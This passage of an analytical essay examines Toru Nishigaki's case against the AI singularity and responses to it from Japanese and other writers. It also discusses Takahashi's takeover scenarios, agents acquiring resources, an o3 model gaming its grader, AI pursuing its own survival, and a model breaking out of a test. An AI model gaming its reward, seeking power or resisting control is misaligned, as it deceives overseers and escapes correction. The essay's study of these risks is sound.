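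The best reply on Nishigaki's behalf is that performance is always measured against somebody's purposes. People decide which domains are of interest, what counts as a solution and when an answer is good enough. A machine that scores above every human is then an extraordinary instrument for human ends, and calling it a superior intelligence overlooks the people whose purposes give the score its meaning. Logan and Braga (2020) similarly object in *AI and the Singularity* that advocates of the singularity leave purpose, goals and values, among much else, out of their notion of intelligence.

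Nishigaki's reading of Meillassoux helps explain this reply. An organism survives by selecting what matters to it and ignoring the rest. It can die by ignoring too much, or by taking an interest in so much that it dissolves. Nishigaki sees the second danger in the modern wish to extend knowledge without limit, and regards AI as part of that wish. If intelligence means knowing what matters to one's own life, a machine that is not alive has no intelligence, however well it performs.

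This protects the claim that machines will not become superior minds with purposes of their own, but it doesn't support a forecast that people will remain better than machines at the things people care about. Human achievements are also measured by standards that other people set. A mathematician who had proved VP ≠ VNP would have been celebrated for solving Valiant's problem, and nobody would have called her a mere instrument of Valiant's purposes. Harvey thinks an automated system now outperforms every human at solving hard mathematical problems. He limits the claim to that part of research, and Nishigaki's reply is more persuasive about the rest, such as deciding which problems are worth solving.

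### Autonomy as one constraint among six

Another Japanese researcher, Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN, asked in a 2018 paper what might stop machine intelligence from advancing. The English version, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), identifies six constraints, of which autonomy is only one.

| Constraint | What it could limit | Takahashi's assessment |
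|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Coping with varied and unexpected situations without instructions | Physics does not forbid human-level ability, but the cost is unknown |
| Improving its own structure | Designing a better system with the same computing power | Easier if the design divides into modules, which was untested at human level |
| Energy efficiency | Computation per unit of energy | Matching the brain is possible; going far beyond it on conventional computers takes a lot of energy |
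| Updating hardware | The pace of physical improvement | New hardware needs experiments, which take time |
| Relative advantage | Predicting and outmanoeuvring rivals | A slight lead is not enough |
| Locality | The response speed of a system spread over a distance | The speed of light sets a limit |

Some of these limits can be estimated. Takahashi puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a calculation that erased ten bits could use tens of thousands of times less energy than one in the brain. The limit on one system's advantage over another is tighter. If each step has ten possible outcomes, looking *d* steps ahead means examining 10ᵈ possibilities, so a rival with ten times the computing power can look only one step further.

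Takahashi expects one of four outcomes, depending on which constraints hold. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions and remain below human level. In the ecosystem scenario, there are many interdependent agents, and none can become dominant. In the multipolar scenario, an agent could in principle become dominant, but treaties or other outside factors prevent it. In the singleton scenario, one agent gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

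Nishigaki's conclusion is closest to the upper-bound scenario, but Takahashi means something different by autonomy. He defines it as the ability to perceive, judge and act without instructions, and suggests measuring it by how long a machine can do so. A machine could be highly autonomous by this definition and still be heteronomous in Nishigaki's sense. Takahashi also thinks physics permits human-level ability, based on the materialist assumption that a system computationally identical to the brain's connections would have the same cognitive abilities. Nishigaki would reject that assumption if it meant that the copy had a mind. To reject it as a claim about performance alone, he would have to explain why an exact functional copy would perform worse than the brain.

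Takahashi's analysis also gives a better reason than Nishigaki's to doubt that a computer network could "awaken" as a single superintelligence. Signals between distant machines take time, so a mind spread across the world would respond slowly to events. This delay is measurable, and engineers could reduce it by placing the machines closer together.

### Danger without autonomy

A heteronomous system can be dangerous if people give it a badly specified goal. For example, a hospital might tell an AI system to reduce the number of complaints patients file each month. If the system predicted that better care would cut complaints from 100 to 60, while moving the complaint form to an obscure page would cut them to 5, it would move the form and so pursue the hospital's goal exactly as stated. Training can produce a similar mismatch even when nobody writes down the wrong goal, as it did with the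 o3 model that broke promises to satisfy its grader.

A more capable system could do more damage for the same reason. Takahashi argues that agents tend to acquire computing power and access to sensors, because better predictions improve their chances of achieving their goals. This argument requires the agent to have a goal, but the goal can come from any source. He suggests that whether one system could come to dominate may depend on whether designers can limit the tendency to acquire these resources.

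People could lose control of AI without being dominated by it. In Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, people depend on many interacting agents, as they now depend on power grids, and can no longer shut the agents down. If the agents or the links between them are complex enough, their combined behaviour also becomes unpredictable. Takahashi allows that every agent in this scenario could be less intelligent than a human.

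## His explanation of singularity belief, and the response in Japan

Nishigaki considers the singularity a myth, and in chapter 5 of *AI原論* he tries to explain why so many capable engineers believe in it. He traces their wish for absolute knowledge to monotheism, by which he means Christian thought with ancient Judaism at its core. He particularly wants to know why people in Europe and America readily accept transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits.

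### From a creator God to the singularity

According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki explains transhumanism through three religious ideas. The first is a single God who created the universe and has a plan to save people. The second is that God wrote the design of the universe in logos, a Greek word for reason or speech, so correct reasoning can reach the truth. The third is a chosen people, originally the clergy, who alone can interpret the logos and pursue justice.

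He then follows these ideas through history. Paul taught that anyone who believes will be saved, which opened a Jewish hope to everyone else, and Rome's rulers legalised Christianity because it helped keep order. In 325 the Council of Nicaea adopted the doctrine of the Trinity, which Nishigaki considers convenient for rulers because, if the words of Jesus are the words of God, whoever preaches them has absolute authority. He also thinks the doctrine allows a human being to approach God or even merge with God. He believes AI research confuses imitating people with reaching universal truth, and he traces this confusion to the doctrine.

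Later the Enlightenment turned frightened believers into rational individuals who worked for scientific and social progress. Calvinists added predestination, the belief that God has already decided whom to save, and came to treat worldly success as evidence of having been chosen. Nishigaki sees a new chosen people in the technology business, where the rich are saved. He describes the singularity as a new mystical story for everyone else, the many people whom the economy leaves behind.

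### What the religious history can explain

This religious explanation doesn't show that the singularity won't happen. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe grew from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers accepted it after they detected radiation left over from the hot early universe. Ishida (2018), in *The Dissolution of the Self*, extends the religious explanation to all of modern science, arguing that it grew out of the search for simple laws that God had hidden in nature. If she is right, the same background also helped produce sound science such as the law of gravity.

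A history like Nishigaki's is more useful when people believe something much more firmly than the evidence warrants, as some singularity believers did in 2018. This is less true of forecasters today who expect AI to speed up its own development because AI agents already do part of the research at OpenAI. They may be wrong, but readers can check their reasons without referring to theology.

The historical argument also has weaknesses. Some emperors after Nicaea, such as Constantius II, supported opponents of its creed, which is odd if the doctrine suited rulers so well. Orthodox Christians believe that God became human in Jesus, but not in every preacher. Churches from Ethiopia to Russia have taught the Trinity for well over a thousand years, so the doctrine can't by itself explain why the singularity became popular in California.

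Some evidence supports Nishigaki. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, wanted humanity to use science to raise the dead. More recently, the investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist as a force blocking a transhumanist heaven on earth, according to Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026). These cases show that some people combine religious and transhumanist ideas, but not how many singularity believers got their expectations from religion. In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) makes a more cautious claim than Nishigaki's, attributing people's relationship with AI both to Western religious culture and to universal hopes and needs.

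### The remarks about Jewish scientists

Nishigaki begins his history by noting that many outstanding computer scientists, including Kurzweil and Google's founders, have Jewish ancestry. This is the weakest part of his argument. We can't infer a person's beliefs from their ancestry, and Jewish scientists have also been prominent in fields unrelated to the singularity. Norbert Wiener, whose cybernetics led to Nishigaki's own theory, was Jewish and repeatedly warned against trusting machines with human decisions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who was also Jewish, gave the same warning. He wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and became one of AI's best-known critics.

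The explanation is also inconsistent. Nishigaki blames the doctrine of the Trinity for the confusion in AI, but Judaism rejects that doctrine, so Kurzweil's Jewish background can't have given it to him. Antisemites have long attributed modern finance and science to Jewish influence, so a claim of this type needs far better evidence than a list of famous names.

The information scholar Kawashima Shigeo takes a more reasonable approach in a book of the early 2020s on AI ethics, where he discusses particular religious ideas. He cites the computer scientist Mitchell Marcus on Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition in which God creates the world by combining letters. The argument is that if God made people in his own image, they too should be able to create with letters, and a programmer does something similar. The resemblance is real, but Jewish thought can equally support the opposite attitude.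 Religion & Liberty's *Reason and Revelation in the Singularity* describes a book by Harris Bor, who calls the singularity a "quasi-religious" notion and draws on Jewish tradition to resist it.

### Singularity belief in Japan and China

If singularity belief required monotheism, it should be rare where monotheism is weak. Kawashima compares religious attitudes to artificial life in the West and Japan. In the West, making a humanlike being meant intruding on God's work, so *Frankenstein* ends in disaster. But reverence for God also tempted people to imitate him, as in the legend of the golem, a clay figure brought to life with letters. Japanese myth has no god who makes humanity, and Japanese people have more often seen spirit in mountains, animals and man-made objects. The robot boy of the comic *Astro Boy* finds a place in society, and Sony's robot dog AIBO sold well. Kawashima concludes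 that both traditions encouraged people to build artificial life, though he adds that AI's basic technical direction came from the West. The wish to create artificial life is also older than Christianity, since in Greek myth the god Hephaestus made the automaton Talos.

Nishigaki could reply that Astro Boy is a friend, not a source of absolute knowledge. But East Asia also has people who expect machines to overtake us. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, predicted computers with an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described human-level AI as a step toward a superintelligence that improves itself. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity hand technological leadership to digital life. All of them may have taken the idea from Western authors. If so, people can adopt the idea without the religion, and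 the religion does not explain why they hold it now.

Kawashima offers a better explanation, taken largely from Nishigaki's own theory of information. He begins with the 1940s, when Shannon's theory and Wiener's cybernetics appeared, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced the neuron to a calculation. People then used the word "information" both for Shannon's bits and for what matters to an organism. Brains and computers came to look as if they processed the same thing, so it seemed natural to compare their speeds. Bostrom, for instance, compared a microprocessor's 2 billion operations a second with a neuron's roughly 200, a ratio of ten million to one.

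Kawashima expects theories like the singularity to keep returning as long as people compare brains and computers on a single scale. His account explains why the belief appeared in the twentieth century and why Japanese engineers share it, neither of which the Trinity can explain. It doesn't show that the comparison is mistaken, since a single scale may be adequate for some abilities.

### Who is responsible when an AI helps to decide?

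Nishigaki's practical worry holds up despite the problems with his religious history. Yamamoto reports that in chapter 4 of *AI原論*, Nishigaki considers the view that people are responsible for a choice if they could have chosen something else. He says an AI can't be responsible because it only follows its algorithm and so has no such freedom. This argument is a little hasty, because a chess program also compares many moves before it picks one. His real reason is that an AI is heteronomous. One simpler reason not to blame a program is that it owns nothing with which to compensate a victim.

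Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, uses the theory of autopoiesis to reach the same conclusion. He argues that AI systems are allopoietic and must serve purposes that people set, so the ethics of AI comes down to the ethics of the people involved. The o3 model that pursued its grader's approval complicates the premise that people set an AI's purposes, but its developers trained it and are still responsible for it. Kawashima also warns that people easily grow fond of machines modelled on living things. If many people do, society may have to respond, but he would still not class an AI with human beings or with companies, which the law treats as persons.

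Responsibility becomes hard to assign when people and AI make decisions together. Nishigaki imagines an investor who blames a loss on an AI's instructions, and notes that people online may not even know whether they are dealing with a program. Or suppose a bank's AI scores 300 loan applications a day and one employee must approve every decision, which leaves her about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. If she wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can say she made the decision, she can say she followed the score, and the software company can say the score was only advice. Nishigaki fears that the whole concept of responsibility could collapse in this way, and that those in charge could use an AI as cover for racial discrimination.

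He connects this with religion by comparing AI to an oracle. People can secretly manipulate an AI, as they can any machine. If its operators present it as an independent mind and persuade the public to accept its output as a divine message, the result is what he calls a skilful "religious domination" for the twenty-first century. He recalls that people destroyed cultures and exploited much of the world using a religion founded to help the poor. The danger requires only that people defer to the AI's output without asking who arranged it, so it can arise without superintelligence or even a very good AI.

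Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender make a similar complaint about current language. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), published by MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, they object to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They have a point about responsibility, but engineers still need a word for a system that does what its developers did not intend. One can say both that a model broke out of a test and that the company should have prevented it.

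People can still be held responsible for decisions made with AI if organisations keep good records. The technology blogger Narisako (2026), in *AIは「なぜそうしたのか」を説明できるか*, describes several attempts to require this. France's data-protection authority, for example, asks whether an organisation has logged the data, confidence level and software version behind a decision, so that it can explain the decision afterwards. Japan's economy ministry issued guidance on civil liability for AI in April 2026, and its cases include self-driving robots. In the bank example, a log could show what the employee saw and how often she overruled the score, but it would not settle how to divide the blame between her and the manager who gave her ninety seconds.

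Sometimes no single decision is at fault. Kawashima's book discusses the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9% within minutes. Trading programs sold shares to protect their own funds, which triggered more sales. Every program was allopoietic, but Kawashima thinks that together they took part in the social system's autonomy, which no individual controls. This moves him somewhat away from his earlier paper's simple reduction to human ethics, because it is no longer obvious which humans should be held responsible. In *Collective responsibility under AI network* (2019), he supports shared responsibility and opposes a proposal in the European Parliament to recognise "electronic persons". Shared responsibility avoids blaming the machine, but unless the law also specifies whom to sue first, a victim could face ten partly responsible companies and be paid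 by none of them.

### Intelligence amplification

Nishigaki's alternative to AI as an independent mind is IA (intelligence amplifier or amplification), an idea that goes back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in the 1950s. People would use computers to strengthen their own ability to live and think, but would still make the judgements themselves. Nishigaki doesn't oppose the technology. Kodansha, which published *AI原論*, presents his 2026 book as a "third way" that neither simply affirms AI nor rejects it.

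The mathematician Konno Hokuto gives an example in *AIについての追記* (2026), his advice for people who want to study with him at the University of Tokyo. Konno sees mathematics as something people do in order to understand, so a growing number of computer-checked theorems means little to him by itself. He tells students to judge each use of AI by whether it deepens their own understanding. He advises those who stop thinking as soon as they see an answer to avoid it altogether, but says those stuck on a gap in a textbook may do better to ask an AI than to read on in confusion. His test of understanding is whether they can then explain everything to other people, line by line and without notes. He says he now thinks more and uses more paper than before, because AI helps him construct examples he never had time for.

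Konno does not cite Nishigaki, but his rule offers a way to tell amplification from replacement, which the slogan "IA, not AI" does not. The same program can do either, depending on how somebody uses it. The rule works because the purpose of a mathematics degree is the student's understanding. A hospital, however, wants correct diagnoses, and if the AI is more accurate alone than with a doctor's corrections, insisting on amplification would harm patients. IA also does not specify whose intelligence the machine amplifies, so the wealthy owners who worry Nishigaki could use it to amplify theirs.

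### Readers who took up the critique

Yamamoto, reviewing *AI原論* in 2019, agrees with nearly all of it, including IA and the definition of autonomy. His additions come mostly from economics and do not depend on machines being heteronomous. In *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising creates the wants that production then satisfies. Yamamoto thinks AI recommendations extend this effect. An online shop that learns from a customer's browsing can influence what she wants next, and she may be unable to say how far the choice was her own. This is a problem for economists who treat purchases as free and rational choices. He also points out that AI trained on biased records can unintentionally reinforce the bias, which is another reason not to treat its scores for credit or reoffending as an oracle.

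In the same year, Yoneyama (2019) reviewed *基礎情報学のフロンティア*, a collection on whether AI can live in a world of its own. The review, *Toru NISHIGAKI. The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics*, appeared in the journal *Socio-Informatics*.

Ishida, a philosopher in the phenomenological tradition, draws on Nishigaki and finds his case against the singularity the most persuasive available. She had used singularity theory in an earlier paper and wanted to correct the impression that she accepted it. She takes from him the objections about absolute knowledge, heteronomy and monotheism, along with two older problems of AI: how symbols get their meaning, and how a machine copes with situations outside its prepared framework. She adds that computers rest on logic, and that logicians have never produced a language that can express everything. But people have no such language either, so it is hard to see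 why the lack of one should stop a machine from overtaking them.

Her paraphrase changes the theory in places. She defines an autonomous system as one that can deal with problems by itself, whereas Nishigaki asks where its rules come from. A capable AI agent could meet her definition much more easily than his. She also uses "speculative realism" for the view that the world looks as it does because humans see it that way, but the term refers to the philosophy of Meillassoux, who was trying to get beyond that view.

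Ishida nevertheless thinks the fusion of people and machines is worth studying, because philosophers should examine any situation they can conceive. Her imagined successor species, *Homo machinalius*, can replace its body and rewrite its memories at will. A single lifelong self would then no longer be necessary, and individual responsibility and free will would disappear with it. She argues that people before modern times had no such self either. Nishigaki fears that AI will obscure who is responsible, but that question would hardly arise for the species Ishida describes.

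### Japanese writers who disagree

Nishiyama, Matsuo and Kobayashi (2020) present the broadest opposing view in *Soutaika suru Chisei* ("the relativization of knowledge"). They claim that human intelligence, living things and AI share one mechanism. Nishiyama is a former senior economy ministry official, Matsuo is a leading Japanese deep learning researcher, and Kobayashi is an economist.

In a later summary, *人工知能がもたらす新しい世界像*, Nishiyama (2023) describes the mechanism using the Markov blanket, a concept from machine learning. This is a boundary, such as a cell membrane, that separates inside from outside and controls what passes between them. Part of it senses the surroundings and part acts on them. A living thing survives by reducing the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. If an animal expects water at a bend in the river and finds none, it can revise its expectation or walk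 on until it reaches water. Small systems combine into larger ones, as when cells form organs, and the combinations that predict well persist.

Nishiyama does not discuss Nishigaki, and his argument only partly answers Nishigaki's. He says that AlphaGo discovered winning patterns and did not just follow rules from its designers. Nishigaki would accept this and ask who designed the training. The shared mechanism also leaves out a difference that matters to Nishigaki, which is that a cell may die if it predicts badly, while a language model remains stored until somebody deletes it. But Nishiyama describes intelligence as local adaptation and explicitly uses no global standard of rationality, so one of Nishigaki's main charges, that of expecting absolute knowledge, hardly applies to him.

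Other researchers hope to give machines more of what organisms have. *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか* (Moriyama, 2026) reports a lecture by Kuniyoshi Yasuo, head of the University of Tokyo's AI centre, who regards a body, cognitive development and "humanity" as the keys to the next generation of robots. Kuniyoshi is describing a research programme rather than replying to Nishigaki.

Yamakawa and Matsuo go furthest. They think that humans with ever more powerful technology will probably fight over resources and may destroy the biosphere. They argue that a society of digital beings could avoid this, because it could design new members that do not resemble their parents, share those designs widely and run only as many individuals as it needed. They acknowledge that present digital technology can't sustain itself without people, so humans would have to guide the transition. But they also doubt that people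 could keep control, since a sufficiently intelligent AI would tend to pursue its own survival whatever its original goal.

Yamakawa and Matsuo's case depends on the premise that the universal goal of life is the "survival of information". They admit they cannot deduce this, and adopt it partly because they see no better candidate. This premise contradicts Nishigaki, but they do not argue against him. By his definition of information, if digital beings are not alive, their records would preserve nothing of value once the last organism had died. To answer him, Yamakawa and Matsuo would have to show that the records could matter to the machines themselves.
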